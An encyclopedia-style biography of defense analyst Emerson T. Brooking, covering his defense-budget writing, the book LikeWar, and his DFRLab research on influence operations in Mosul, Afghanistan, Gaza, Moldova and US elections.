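# Emerson T. Brooking: career and work on information warfare

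## Career: the Council on Foreign Relations, the Atlantic Council and the Pentagon

Emerson T. Brooking is an American defense analyst who writes about information warfare, the use of true or false information to gain advantage over an opponent in war or politics. He is best known for *LikeWar: The Weaponization of Social Media* (2018), which he wrote with the strategist P. W. Singer. From 2019 he worked mainly at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he studied influence operations. These are organised campaigns to shape what a foreign or domestic public sees and thinks, often run by people who hide their involvement. His most recent research concerns propaganda that ends up in the data used to train AI models.

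Brooking holds a BA in political science and classical studies from the University of Pennsylvania, according to his contributor biography at Tech Policy Press. He started out in conventional defense policy, and his early articles deal with budgets, troops and equipment.

### Defense policy at the Council on Foreign Relations

His first known post was research associate for defense policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. He worked there on defense budgeting and strategy, the national security bureaucracy and relations between civilians and the military, according to the press release announcing his later appointment at the Atlantic Council (Atlantic Council, 2019). Much of what he published in those years appeared on the news site Defense One, usually with Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon official, as co-author. They wrote about the monthly cost of the air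 campaign against the Islamic State, NATO's commitment to Afghanistan, and more than 6,000 Afghan interpreters whose route to safety in the United States was due to close at the end of the year.

Davidson and Brooking (2014) published *In Foreign Policy Debates Ahead, Look to Echoes of 2006* in the week of the November 2014 midterm elections, which went badly for President Obama's party. The piece compared Obama's position with that of George W. Bush in 2006, when Bush's approval rating stood at 37 percent, only a fifth of Americans thought the country was winning in Iraq, and the Republicans lost 31 seats in the House and six in the Senate. Bush then dismissed his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Instead of withdrawing from Iraq, he sent more troops and adopted a counterinsurgency strategy, largely without the Democrats' help.

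Davidson and Brooking expected that Obama could use the same freedom to set a policy toward the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, revisit the pace of withdrawal from Afghanistan, and sign a nuclear agreement with Iran even if the Senate never ratified it. They thought the new Republican majority was too divided on foreign policy to take the lead, though it might influence the fight against the Islamic State. Their forecast was fairly accurate, though a single precedent was thin support for it. Obama concluded the Iran agreement in July 2015 and slowed the Afghan withdrawal that October.

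Two months after the midterms, Dickey and Brooking (2015) compared Chinese and American infantry equipment in *Are the Chinese Failing To Equip Their Infantry?*. They cited a Chinese newspaper's report that the People's Liberation Army spent only $1,523 on equipping each soldier. The average American serviceman deployed with nearly $20,500 of personal kit, about thirteen times as much. The two armies' rifles cost nearly the same ($690 for the Chinese Type-95, $768 for the American M4), so almost all of the gap came from other equipment. Most Chinese helmets were steel, of a Second World War type, each company had two radio sets, and compasses were not standard issue. Dickey and Brooking concluded that China wanted its soldiers to shoot well but was much less concerned with how they would fare under return fire.

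They cautioned that goods cost less in China, where a Big Mac sold for roughly half the American price, and that the American figure described soldiers on their way to a war, while China had no large deployment to equip. Doubling the Chinese figure to allow for prices would still leave a gap of nearly seven to one. They also claimed that a modern Chinese soldier's equipment compared poorly even with that of an American draftee in Vietnam. This claim is weaker, because by their own numbers the Vietnam kit cost about $1,300 in 2014 dollars, less than the Chinese one.

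The most technical of the Council articles concerns the Pentagon's war budget. In *The Wars Are Over, the Military Spending Lives On* (The Fiscal Times, 2015), Brooking set out to explain why a fund for fighting wars stayed large after most of the troops had come home. He and Davidson also wrote about the fund for Defense One, and she may well have contributed to this article, which uses "we" for its estimates. The Pentagon's base budget paid to organise, train and equip the armed forces, while the Overseas Contingency Operations fund, or OCO, paid for actual operations. Because a president had to ask Congress for OCO money, the fund also served as a check on the power to wage war.

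By 2015 the division between the base defense budget and the Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO) fund had blurred. Congressional leaders wanted $496 billion for the base budget and roughly $89 billion for OCO, while Obama had requested $534 billion and $51 billion. Both plans came to about $585 billion, but the White House was threatening a veto. Brooking estimated that an average of 13,500 American troops would be in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2016, down more than 90% from a peak of 187,000 in 2008. Under the congressional plan, the OCO fund would have fallen less than 60% from its peak of $211 billion.

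His explanation was partly bureaucratic. A long war wears out equipment and uses up ammunition, and nobody in the Pentagon could settle how much of the replacement cost belonged to the war. Lawmakers had once tried to use the fund to buy F-22 fighters, which had never flown in Iraq or Afghanistan. He also pointed to costs that vary little with troop numbers. An aircraft carrier group in the Gulf costs the same to maintain however many soldiers are ashore, and a headquarters needs much the same staff for 5,000 combat troops as for 50,000.

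The veto threat stemmed from the Budget Control Act of 2011, which capped base defense spending but exempted OCO. Congress could therefore avoid the cap by labeling spending as an emergency, and its plan moved $38 billion into OCO for that purpose, including $7 billion of ordinary pay. Obama had openly broken the cap to force a new negotiation, because domestic programs such as food stamps were also capped and had no such exemption. Brooking thought the arrangement was bad for both the Pentagon and Congress. The Pentagon could not plan multi-year purchases with money granted one year at a time, and Congress found it harder to see how the Pentagon spent it. He predicted that a large OCO would remain for the foreseeable future, and the separate fund lasted until the Biden administration dropped it from the 2022 budget request.

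None of these three articles deals with social media. Defense One's archive of his work, *Emerson T. Brooking*, lists eleven articles. The six oldest, all from his years at the Council, concern defense policy. The other five, from 2016 onward, concern online conflict, foreign interference in elections or threats to American democracy.

### The turn to online conflict

The change was less sudden than it appears in the archive, because Brooking was already treating the internet as a place where a war was going on while his official subject was still the defense budget. In March 2015, three months before the war-budget article, he proposed in *Foreign Policy* that the US government support Anonymous, a loose collective of activist hackers who were attacking the Islamic State's websites and social media accounts, and pay them in bitcoin, as IBTimes UK reported at the time. He complained that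 a government able to run an air campaign from nearly 6,000 miles away was close to powerless against the Islamic State. The proposal has obvious difficulties, including how a government would answer for what anonymous contractors did with its money.

The Council made him a research fellow sometime after June 2015, and the fellowship had ended by the book's launch in 2018, but the exact years are uncertain. He was still a research associate when the war-budget article appeared, and *LikeWar (DC Launch)*, the notice for the launch event at New America, Singer's think tank, called him a former research fellow.

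Most of the work on *LikeWar* overlaps with this period. Brooking and Singer wrote in *War Goes Viral* (Defense One, 2016), a reprint of their cover story for *The Atlantic*, that they had begun studying social media as a tool of armed conflict more than a year earlier. New America said the research for the book took five years, which, counting back from publication, would put its start in 2013, before any of the articles described above. The two accounts are compatible because "more than a year" is imprecise.

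Some claims about Brooking's time at the Council on Foreign Relations rest only on author biographies. The Atlantic Council called him the youngest researcher in a generation to receive a research fellowship there, and Quartz's *Emerson Brooking* makes the claim in almost the same words. Both likely draw on one text, probably his own, and neither gives his age or names an earlier fellow for comparison. The same two biographies are the source for the claim that he advised the National Security Council, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies on information warfare. This is plausible given his subject and employer, but the biographies give no dates and do not describe the advice. According to Tech Policy Press, Forbes named him to its 2019 "30 Under 30" list. He has also been a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership separate from his jobs there.

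### The Digital Forensic Research Lab

On 8 March 2019 the Atlantic Council announced that Brooking had joined its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) as a resident fellow. The lab investigates influence operations and online conflict. Graham Brookie, who directed the lab when it hired Brooking, now oversees a group of Atlantic Council technology programs that includes DFRLab, the GeoTech Center and the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, according to the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie*.

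The lab's basic method is open-source investigation, which is research using publicly available material such as posts, satellite images and web records. An investigator might notice that a few hundred accounts posted the same sentence within an hour, then check when the accounts were created, which websites they link to and who registered those sites. A building or road in the background of a photograph or video can show where it was taken. The advantage of this method is that anyone can repeat the steps. Its weak point is usually attribution, which means judging from evidence who is behind an operation. Public traces can show that accounts acted together without showing who paid for them, and platforms or intelligence agencies often hold the records that would identify who was responsible.

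In February 2022 the lab's researchers were publishing reports on Russian troop movements and on the Kremlin's attempts to justify incursions into Ukraine. In April they documented the Kremlin's claim that Ukraine had staged the killing of civilians in Bucha. In such cases researchers investigate the military facts and the propaganda together, because they test an official story by comparing it with what people on the ground filmed.

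The Atlantic Council hired Brooking to lead work on the policy uses of the lab's research and to study how manipulating information affects international security more broadly. The job required him to explain to officials and companies what the investigators' findings meant for them. His years of writing about the Pentagon's budget and bureaucracy had prepared him reasonably well for this.

In about 2022, DFRLab's *Emerson T. Brooking* listed him as a resident senior fellow who had led an initiative to protect the integrity of the 2020 US election. By January 2025, DFRLab had added the title of director of strategy. It described him as overseeing the center's efforts to "identify, expose, and disrupt foreign information manipulation" and regularly advising American technology companies. These descriptions come from his employer and establish his responsibilities, but not how much manipulation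 the lab disrupted.

### The Pentagon and the 2023 Cyber Strategy

From 2022 to 2023 Brooking took leave from the lab to work at the Pentagon as a cyber policy adviser. He served in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose civilian staff advise the secretary of defense on strategy and plans. According to the DFRLab, he was "an author" of the 2023 Department of Defense Cyber Strategy. Strategies of this kind pass through many offices before a secretary approves them, and no public source connects Brooking with any particular passage.

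The strategy itself is classified, but the department published an unclassified summary in September 2023. It treats China as the long-term standard against which American forces must measure themselves and Russia as an acute threat. The department set itself four tasks:

- to defend the nation, which includes disrupting hostile cyber activity before it reaches American networks, a policy known as "defend forward" that the department had adopted in 2018;
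- to prepare to fight and win wars, by making military networks harder to break and by planning cyber operations that support other forces;
- to protect the cyber domain together with allies and partners, partly by helping them to build up their own defenses;
- to build lasting advantages, above all in the workforce, in intelligence and in technology.

After watching Russia use cyber weapons in Ukraine, the department also concluded in the summary that cyber capabilities do little to deter an enemy when held in reserve or used in isolation. It found that they work best in combination with other instruments of national power.

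The 2023 strategy is mainly about cyber operations, a field neighbouring Brooking's own, and is not a statement of the views in *LikeWar*. A cyber operation, in the strategy's sense, acts on computers and networks, either to steal data or to stop a system from working, while an influence operation acts on what people see and believe and may need nothing more technical than a few thousand social media accounts. The two can overlap, most visibly when hackers steal a politician's emails and someone publishes them to sway an election.

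### Status in late 2026

Brooking returned to the lab after his leave. Sources from 2026 give him different titles. A study of propaganda in AI training data, published that April, lists him as director of strategy. In July, the Atlantic Council's *Emerson T. Brooking* listed him as a resident senior fellow and did not mention the director title. By 21 October 2026, the DFRLab biography listed him as a "Former Resident Senior Fellow" and had changed the description of his duties to the past tense.

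He had therefore left by late October 2026. The sequence of titles does not date his departure more precisely, because think tanks can be slow to update staff biographies and a study may carry the title its author held while writing it. No public announcement can be found of when he left or of a new post.

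## LikeWar, the book with P. W. Singer

P. W. Singer was already an established author when he and Brooking began working together. His earlier books include *Wired for War*, on military robots, and he consults for the US military and intelligence agencies. In *LikeWar* (2018), the two describe Singer as a "digital immigrant", who had to learn the internet, and Brooking as a "digital native", who grew up with it.

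Singer and Brooking first reached a wide public with "War Goes Viral", the *Atlantic* cover story of November 2016, which Defense One reprinted. Its main comparison is between social media and the telegraph. When the first transatlantic cable opened in 1858, President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that it would be a bond of perpetual peace, but within days Britain was using it to send military orders. They thought social media was also becoming a tool of war. They borrowed the word "netwar" from John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two RAND Corporation analysts who had used it in 1993 for attempts to alter what a whole population thinks it knows. Singer and Brooking wrote that netwar was a daily reality by 2016, and their examples included Russian trolling and Chinese censorship.

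The book followed in October 2018. It reuses many of the article's cases and adds a theory of why online campaigns work.

### The argument

Singer and Brooking start from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who held that war continues politics by other means. He thought a side wins by finding the enemy's "center of gravity", which is usually an army but can also be a people's will to go on. Direct attacks on that will had mostly failed. German bombing did not break Britain in the Second World War, and the British tuned in to Nazi propaganda radio to laugh at it. Singer and Brooking argue that social media removed this difficulty, because anyone with a phone can now reach the other side's citizens, pick out the sympathetic ones and influence them individually.

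Brooking and Singer also think that hardly any important secret can now be kept for long. A government that cannot hide a fact can still bury it under other material or change how people interpret it. Power in this kind of conflict therefore depends on commanding attention, and they compare each user's attention to a piece of contested territory.

The platforms earn money from clicks and shares, so their algorithms promote posts that get a reaction. People react most to what their friends share and to what they already believe, a tendency called homophily, and each reaction brings them more of the same. Yale researchers found that people were more likely to believe a false headline if they had seen a similar one before, even when it came with a warning. Accuracy doesn't help a post at any stage of this process and may hurt it. Singer and Brooking cite an MIT study of 126,000 Twitter rumors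 in which false stories spread about six times faster than true ones. In 2016 teenagers in Macedonia made up pro-Trump news purely for the advertising revenue. Their story that the Pope had endorsed Trump got three times as many American readers and shares as the top *New York Times* article.

This design is easy to exploit. If a few hundred automated accounts, or bots, post the same hashtag at once, the platform may list it as a trend. Real users then view it, argue about it and share it, and the campaign hardly needs its bots any more. Very large accounts have a similar effect. Researchers who studied 330 million users of the Chinese platform Weibo found that about 300 accounts guided the conversation.

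Singer and Brooking name five techniques that win online: narrative, emotion, authenticity, community and inundation. A narrative is a simple, consistent story that fits what the audience already thinks. Their example is Spencer Pratt, who became one of reality television's highest-paid stars by playing the same villain for years. Of the emotions, anger spreads farthest and fastest, Brooking told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show. Islamic State fighters came across as authentic by posting about the death of the actor Robin Williams as well as the glory of the caliphate. The group's recruiters built community by befriending sympathizers over weeks, often moving from open forums to private messages. Inundation means posting so much that something catches on. The Islamic State put out more than a thousand official releases in one month, and most of them drew little attention.

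The list is plausible, but Singer and Brooking base it mostly on successes. Their examples, which include the Islamic State, Taylor Swift and Donald Trump, don't show how many campaigns followed the same rules and went unnoticed.

Based on this theory, Brooking and Singer want governments to treat online manipulation as a serious security problem, and they doubt that Congress or the defense establishment does. They want social media companies to accept that a handful of engineers now set the rules of political conflict. Singer told Knowledge at Wharton that the platforms' countermeasures were good but had not gone far enough, and that angry customers and the fear of regulation would push them further. He and Brooking also want users to understand that every like or share helps one side.

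Brooking and Singer had already shown in their *Atlantic* article how hard content moderation would be. A ban on videos of killings would remove Islamic State executions, but also the livestream of Philando Castile, a Black motorist whom a Minnesota police officer had shot. That video had prompted a national debate about policing.

### Mosul in 2014

The book's central example is the fall of Mosul, an Iraqi city of 1.8 million people. In the summer of 2014 the Islamic State advanced on it and advertised the attack under the hashtag #AllEyesOnISIS. Supporters abroad installed an app that let the group post from their accounts, and the terrorism researcher J. M. Berger counted as many as 40,000 tweets from the app in one day. The hashtag became the top trend on Arabic Twitter. Videos showed the torture and execution of people who had resisted. As Singer and Brooking tell it, soldiers in Mosul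 followed the advance on their phones and began to slip away. Most of the police followed, and nearly half a million civilians fled. About 1,500 fighters then took the city almost unopposed.

Singer and Brooking compare the Islamic State's offensive with the fall of France in 1940, when radio allowed German tanks to move together and also spread panic among the defenders. In their view, the group ran it like a viral marketing campaign and won a victory that "shouldn't have been possible". Brooking went further on Knowledge at Wharton, calling the recruitment of some 30,000 foreign fighters a direct result of the group's online tactics.

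Brooking and Singer's own evidence supports a smaller claim. In the 2016 article they put the Iraqi garrison at 25,000. In the book they explain that only about 10,000 of these soldiers were real. The rest had deserted long before, or corrupt officers had invented them to collect their pay. That cuts the defenders' advantage from roughly seventeen to one to less than seven to one. The army in that part of Iraq was also undertrained, often unpaid and distrusted by Sunni civilians, and armies in that condition have collapsed without Twitter playing any part.

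It is also unclear how many people in Mosul saw the campaign. Singer and Brooking write that nearly 4 million Iraqis were online, in a country of more than 30 million. Many residents must have heard of the advance in some other way, such as from neighbors. The book describes soldiers watching the atrocities on their screens but gives no figure for how many watched or how many left because of it.

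When the Iraqi army returned to retake the city in October 2016, it brought mobile phone towers and its own hashtag. The Islamic State was still producing propaganda, but this time the army kept attacking, and the battle lasted about nine months. Online terror probably sped up the collapse of 2014, but the garrison was already close to breaking.

### Artificial intelligence in the book

Singer and Brooking treat AI partly as a tool that the platforms would turn to. Their introduction describes it as "machines that mimic and may well surpass humans" and presents it as the engineers' latest attempt to solve human problems with new technology. Singer told Knowledge at Wharton that this habit worried him because technical fixes such as the newsfeed algorithm had each created new problems, and AI was the next such fix.

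LikeWar describes a machine-run Twitter account called "Angee Dixson", which posed as a Christian supporter of Trump. It joined in August 2017 and posted about ninety times a day. Ben Nimmo, then a fellow at the DFRLab, worked out that it was a bot. The account used link shorteners heavily, took some of its phrasing from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and had a picture of a German model as its profile photo. It belonged to a network of at least 60,000 Russian accounts. The day after the news organization ProPublica published an analysis exposing the account, a new fake account attacked ProPublica and drew 24,000 retweets almost at once.

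The bots of 2018 were crude by later standards. The more convincing ones chose their answers from millions of preprogrammed responses, while others just repeated a hashtag. Investigators got much of their evidence from copied phrases and stolen photographs. An operator can now write new text for every account with a language model and generate a face that no image search will find.

Better tools have not necessarily made propaganda more persuasive. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using generative AI. The site then covered a wider range of topics, according to ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch*. In a survey of 880 American adults, the AI-generated articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The wider coverage fits what Singer and Brooking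 wrote about inundation.

### Reviews and military readers

According to its promotional page, *LikeWar* is on the professional reading lists of the US Army, the US Navy, the Royal Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency, though this does not show that anyone taught from the book. The reviews are better evidence of military interest, since two of them came from institutions that educate officers.

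In *Joint Force Quarterly*, the journal of the National Defense University, Swaney (2019) recommended *LikeWar* as a primer for national security professionals. He thought its most original point was that candidates and activists at home now use the same online tactics as states and armed groups. He also faulted it for including little on the US military's own efforts, especially in counterinsurgency, and on what happens when the government of a free society tries to combat "dangerous speech".

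Swaney's main objection was theoretical. Military writers distinguish the character of war, meaning how people fight in a given period, from its nature, meaning what all wars have in common. Swaney accepted that social media was reshaping the character of war, but LikeWar did not convince him that its nature had changed. The book's reliance on Clausewitz made this objection easy to raise. If war has always been a continuation of politics, a new way of mixing the two confirms Clausewitz's theory.

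Steve Leonard, a former Army strategist, reviewed the book for West Point's Modern War Institute. He measured it against the "revolution in military affairs", a 1990s idea that certain inventions, such as the railway and the telegraph, had transformed what armies could do. Leonard agreed that social media had revolutionized access to information and found the Islamic State chapters compelling, but he thought it was still an open question whether social media had transformed warfare itself. He expected that AI combined with social media and open-source information might do so within a decade. His doubt about social media seems right for 2018, when the book's best battlefield example was Mosul.

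### The claims against measured effects

Singer and Brooking wrote *LikeWar* when outsiders had little data on who saw what online. Since then, researchers have measured how many people influence operations reach, whether those people change their minds, and whether the public conversation shifts. The results differ a good deal.

To show the reach of disinformation, the book relies on large totals, such as Facebook's estimate that 126 million users saw Russian disinformation during the 2016 campaign. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had better data for *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, because they could use Meta's records of what users viewed. They examined, over about eight months around the 2020 election, 49 networks that hid who was behind them. The networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, 15% of active users there, and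 3 million on Instagram. Three of the networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. One was political, and the other two appeared to use politics to attract people for profit.

For users who encountered such material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook, and 3% at the 99th percentile. One percent of active users accounted for 55% of all views. Gregory Eady and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2023 for Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016, where 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures. Meta itself identified the 49 networks, so the data exclude any it missed, and the true reach may be higher.

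Singer and Brooking had arguably described much of this. They wrote that a few accounts dominate, that propagandists let others spread the message, and that people lie about politics for money. All three patterns appear in the 2020 data, where accounts outside the three largest networks did much to extend those networks' reach by resharing posts. The 0.3% figure is harder to reconcile with the book's description of the Russian operation of 2016 as "the most politically consequential information attack in history". Singer and Brooking could answer that 2020 was a different election and that platforms had begun to look for such networks.

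The evidence on beliefs gives Singer and Brooking less support. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment during the election in which researchers reduced consenting users' exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. AdNews (2026) reported that more than 15,000 people took part over three months. The researchers found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization, even among those who had previously consumed the most misinformation. The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the study of deceptive networks. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* (2026), the academics had insisted from the start on publishing whatever they found without interference from the company.

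In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) reached a similar result by another method. He combined records of Americans' online activity with two large surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, one covering the 2020 election and the other the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This counts against the book's picture of users sinking ever deeper into realities of their own.

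The best reply Singer and Brooking could make is that such studies look at individuals, while a false story can do its damage through one person in the right position. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister read a fabricated report that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack, and he responded on Twitter with a nuclear threat of his own. The Americans in these studies also weren't soldiers with an enemy approaching, so the findings are relevant to what the book says about American voters but not to what it says about Mosul.

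The claim about attention has held up best. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe their new paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They followed 11 invented stories about the corruption of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread over a year and a half. Each story contained a word that rarely appeared alongside his name. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together until the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry. The researchers measured what share of the X posts naming Zelenskyy also contained the unusual word, before and after each story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of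 the posts about him.

The 8% is a large share for an invented story, and it supports the book's idea that commanding attention is a form of power separate from persuasion. It may overstate the typical case, since the researchers chose well-documented stories, and posts mocking the Cartier story contain the same word as posts by people who believe it. Linvill argues that a changed conversation matters because policymakers mistake it for public opinion. The stories do seem to reach some policymakers, as ScienceBlog reported that members of the US Congress reshared a false claim that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Neither the 8% nor the reshares show whether any member voted differently on Ukraine as a result.

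## Research at the DFRLab on wars, platforms and elections

Many items on Brooking's DFRLab staff page, including bulletins on the war in Ukraine, are collective reports issued under the lab's name. The pieces he signed are a better guide to his own work. They include a 2020 DFRLab brief on Iran's digital influence efforts, written with Suzanne Kianpour, and studies of Afghanistan, Gaza and Moldova.

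### The Taliban's information war

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, having declared hundreds of victories on Twitter before winning them. Some Western observers saw this skill with social media as a sign of a new kind of movement, a "Taliban 2.0". Eleven days after the city fell, Brooking (2021) asked in *Before the Taliban took Afghanistan, it took the internet* whether the group had really changed. He traced twenty years of its propaganda using its own statements and posts, press reports and earlier studies of its Twitter use.

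Mehran (2022) recounts in *The Evolution in the Taliban's Media Strategy* that the Taliban banned photography and television when they first ruled Afghanistan, and banned the internet in early 2001. They dropped the ban on images of living beings in 2002 because photographs of dead Afghan civilians were useful against the Americans. They recorded audio cassettes for villages where few adults could read. They also copied al-Qaeda in Iraq's beheading videos, but found that these alienated Afghans and went back to executing prisoners by gunshot. They launched a website in five languages in 2005, and by 2011 they were posting regularly on Facebook and Twitter.

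The Taliban's main advantage over the government was speed. In 2008 their information minister boasted that Kabul needed 24 hours to put out a press release. During one assault on the city of Kunduz, Taliban fighters held a central intersection for several hours and posted video of it while the NATO mission's spokesman was still denying a major attack. The Taliban's claims were also sometimes accurate. A survey of their 2012 tweets found little exaggeration of enemy troop deaths, although they never acknowledged the thousands of civilians they killed.

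The Afghan government meanwhile damaged its own credibility. In 2017 it had the US military withhold casualty figures, and it ordered a twenty-day shutdown of WhatsApp and Telegram but abandoned it after journalists protested. In October 2020 local officials reported that an Afghan air strike had killed eleven children at a religious school. The government denied any civilian deaths and jailed a local spokesman who refused to repeat the denial.

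Brooking concluded that the Taliban had changed their methods but not their aims, and that their moderate English-language statements served to distract foreigners from ongoing reprisals. The 2022 bans on secondary school and university for girls and women support this conclusion. His further claim, that the information strategy helped the Taliban seize power, is harder to test because the United States had agreed to leave and the government's failures would have lost it support even against a less skilled opponent. He ended by predicting more online conflict over Afghanistan and made no policy recommendation.

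### One war on four platforms

In *Distortion by design*, Brooking, Mashkoor and Malaret (2023) examined how Telegram, X, Meta and TikTok shaped people's first impressions of the Israel-Hamas war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They combined their own observations with company statements, press investigations and other researchers' counts.

At 7:14 that morning, Hamas used Telegram to announce the attack. Its military wing's channel grew by more than half within hours, to 337,000 subscribers, and passed 600,000 within days. Telegram restricted some Hamas-aligned channels only on 23 October, probably under pressure from Apple's and Google's app stores. Its chief executive, Pavel Durov, argued that Telegram could hardly amplify propaganda because users choose which channels to follow. Brooking and colleagues replied that a channel lets its owner broadcast to a large audience without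 being contradicted, and that many of the war's most viral images started on Telegram and then spread to other platforms.

They attributed the spread of false claims on X to recent changes to the product. In April 2023 the company had stopped confirming the identity of notable users and begun selling its blue checkmark for $84 a year, which included higher placement in search results and replies. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined the 250 most popular false or unsupported claims of the war's first week and traced 74% of them to paid accounts. That figure would be more informative if compared with the paid accounts' share of popular true claims, since X promoted everything those accounts posted.

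X also paid popular accounts a share of advertising revenue, which gave them a reason to post constantly. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the company, then still called Twitter, had barred posts about the war from earning money. One war-news account, OSINTdefender, posted 1,937 times between 7 and 21 October, or about 129 times a day. (Brooking and colleagues give 92, apparently because they divided by 21 days instead of 15.) For corrections, X relied on Community Notes, which users write and rate. Bloomberg found that a typical note took about seven hours to appear. By then a false post had collected most of its shares.

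Meta erred in the other direction. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it normally hid a comment when its software was 80% certain it was hostile, but it cut this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If the software's estimates were accurate, a comment at the 25% threshold was three times as likely to be acceptable as hostile. Meta had no comparable automated monitoring of Hebrew until later in October. Instagram also twice suspended accounts of Motaz Azaiza, a well-known journalist in Gaza. Meta denied suppressing anyone deliberately. Brooking and his colleagues didn't claim that it had, but they said its decisions were often one-sided.

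TikTok removed more than 925,000 videos from the conflict region between 7 and 31 October. Its users therefore saw less bloodshed and more commentary than people on Telegram or X. Some American politicians said China had used the app to turn young people against Israel. Brooking and colleagues found the evidence on both sides selective and concluded that they could not measure any bias with confidence, let alone trace it to China.

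They asked platforms to publish precise rules and to preserve posts that document a war, including possible evidence of war crimes, even when moderators remove them from public view. The recommendation is sound, but it leaves open the hard question of who would keep such an archive and who could search it. They studied what the platforms showed or removed but did not test what users came to believe. They disclosed that Meta had funded the DFRLab and said the company had no part in the article.

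### A comment campaign in Moldova

*Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (DFRLab, 2025) investigates why identical comments attacking President Maia Sandu, who wants Moldova to join the European Union, kept appearing on Moldovan Facebook pages. The DFRLab staff page credits the study to Victoria Olari and Brooking, but the study's suggested citation names only Olari, so she probably did most of the investigating.

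The comments all linked to a Telegram channel called "Forbidden Channel", which was created on 13 October 2024, a week before Moldova's referendum on EU membership. Using an analysis tool called Osavul, the investigators found 4,484 coordinated accounts that had posted 15,284 comments by March 2025. The comments appeared on 132 pages, mostly those of news organizations and government institutions, and peaked in December during an energy crisis.

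| | Accounts | Comments | Comments per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,338 | 6,095 | 1.4 |
| Telegram | 146 | 9,189 | 63 |

Most of the Facebook accounts posted once and had disappeared by mid-March, which the investigators attributed to Meta's moderation. A few Telegram accounts posted more than a hundred times a day. Other signs of automation were twelve message templates that recurred across platforms and account names made of random letters and numbers. The most common message, which called Sandu an enemy of the country, appeared word for word 95 times. Other comments praised Ilan Shor, a convicted pro-Kremlin politician, or told Russian speakers that Sandu admired the Nazis.

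The evidence of coordination is strong. However, the DFRLab called Facebook the campaign's main battleground, even though it found 60% of the comments on Telegram. It gave no figures for how many Moldovans read the comments, and it did not identify who ran or paid for the campaign. Praise for Shor shows who stood to gain, but it is weaker evidence of who was responsible than a payment record would be. The study contains no recommendations.

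Reporters later obtained better evidence about a Moldovan operation by going undercover. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, journalists from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper *Ziarul de Gardă* posed as activists and joined secret Telegram groups and online training sessions run by a "digital army" with ties to Moscow. The BBC identified ninety accounts. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) linked them to an operation that had begun in the fall of 2024 and that the lab had been monitoring since January.

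### Foreign interference in American elections

On 21 October 2019 Facebook took down 50 Instagram accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" active in the 2016 election, according to Graphika's *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*. Brooking's election work began eight days later with a *Washington Post* op-ed, *Russians are meddling in the Democratic primary. Is anyone paying attention?* (Brooking, 2019). He noted that the accounts had reached about 147,000 American users, with a focus on Florida, and worried that nobody knew how such an operation would affect a crowded primary. He argued that suspicion of Russian interference could poison the contest as much as the interference itself, and that President Trump would exploit that suspicion.

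The accounts posed a modest threat. Facebook's Nathaniel Gleicher said they had struggled to attract followers because their operators were trying so hard to avoid detection (The Moscow Times, 2019). Brooking's point about suspicion has held up, partly because of evidence he helped collect.

The DFRLab biography does not name the 2020 election initiative he led. The best-documented project from that period is the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, a public database he directed with Graham Brookie. It covered 65 allegations involving 17 countries at its launch, according to DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020), and 80 allegations by late October, according to its *Evaluating contradictory foreign interference allegations in the 2020 U.S. election* (2020). To be included, a case had to involve mainly digital interference, relate to the election, and either offer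 something new or come from someone newsworthy.

The researchers judged each allegation against 18 true-or-false statements and gave one point for each that applied.

| Group | Points | Examples of what earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 5 | The accuser has no financial stake, no link to a campaign and no record of spreading false claims |
| Objectivity | 3 | The accuser uses neutral language and an accurate headline |
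| Evidence | 5 | The accuser names those responsible, shows their methods and puts the operation's impact in context |
| Transparency | 5 | The accuser explains the method, shares data and admits limitations |

The lab treated allegations scoring 15 or more as especially reliable and advised careful scrutiny of those scoring six or below. Because all points count equally, an accusation with no evidence could still score eight if it was carefully worded and came from a neutral source. One evidence point is for information that only the accuser could have, such as classified intelligence, and one transparency point is for claims that outsiders can replicate, so few allegations can earn both. The Moldova study would lose points for not naming the people responsible and for saying little about impact.

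A separate measure was the total Facebook, Twitter and Reddit engagement with articles about an allegation during the following week. Two of the allegations with the most impact were among the least transparent. One was the vague February 2020 report that US officials had told Bernie Sanders's campaign about Russian attempts to interfere. This was close to what Brooking had feared in October, that an unproven suspicion would hang over the Democratic primary.

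The DFRLab also found that technology companies generally made the most transparent allegations, while those from US officials mostly lacked public evidence. The first finding favors the industry of one of the lab's funders, but readers can use the published checklist to score the cases themselves.

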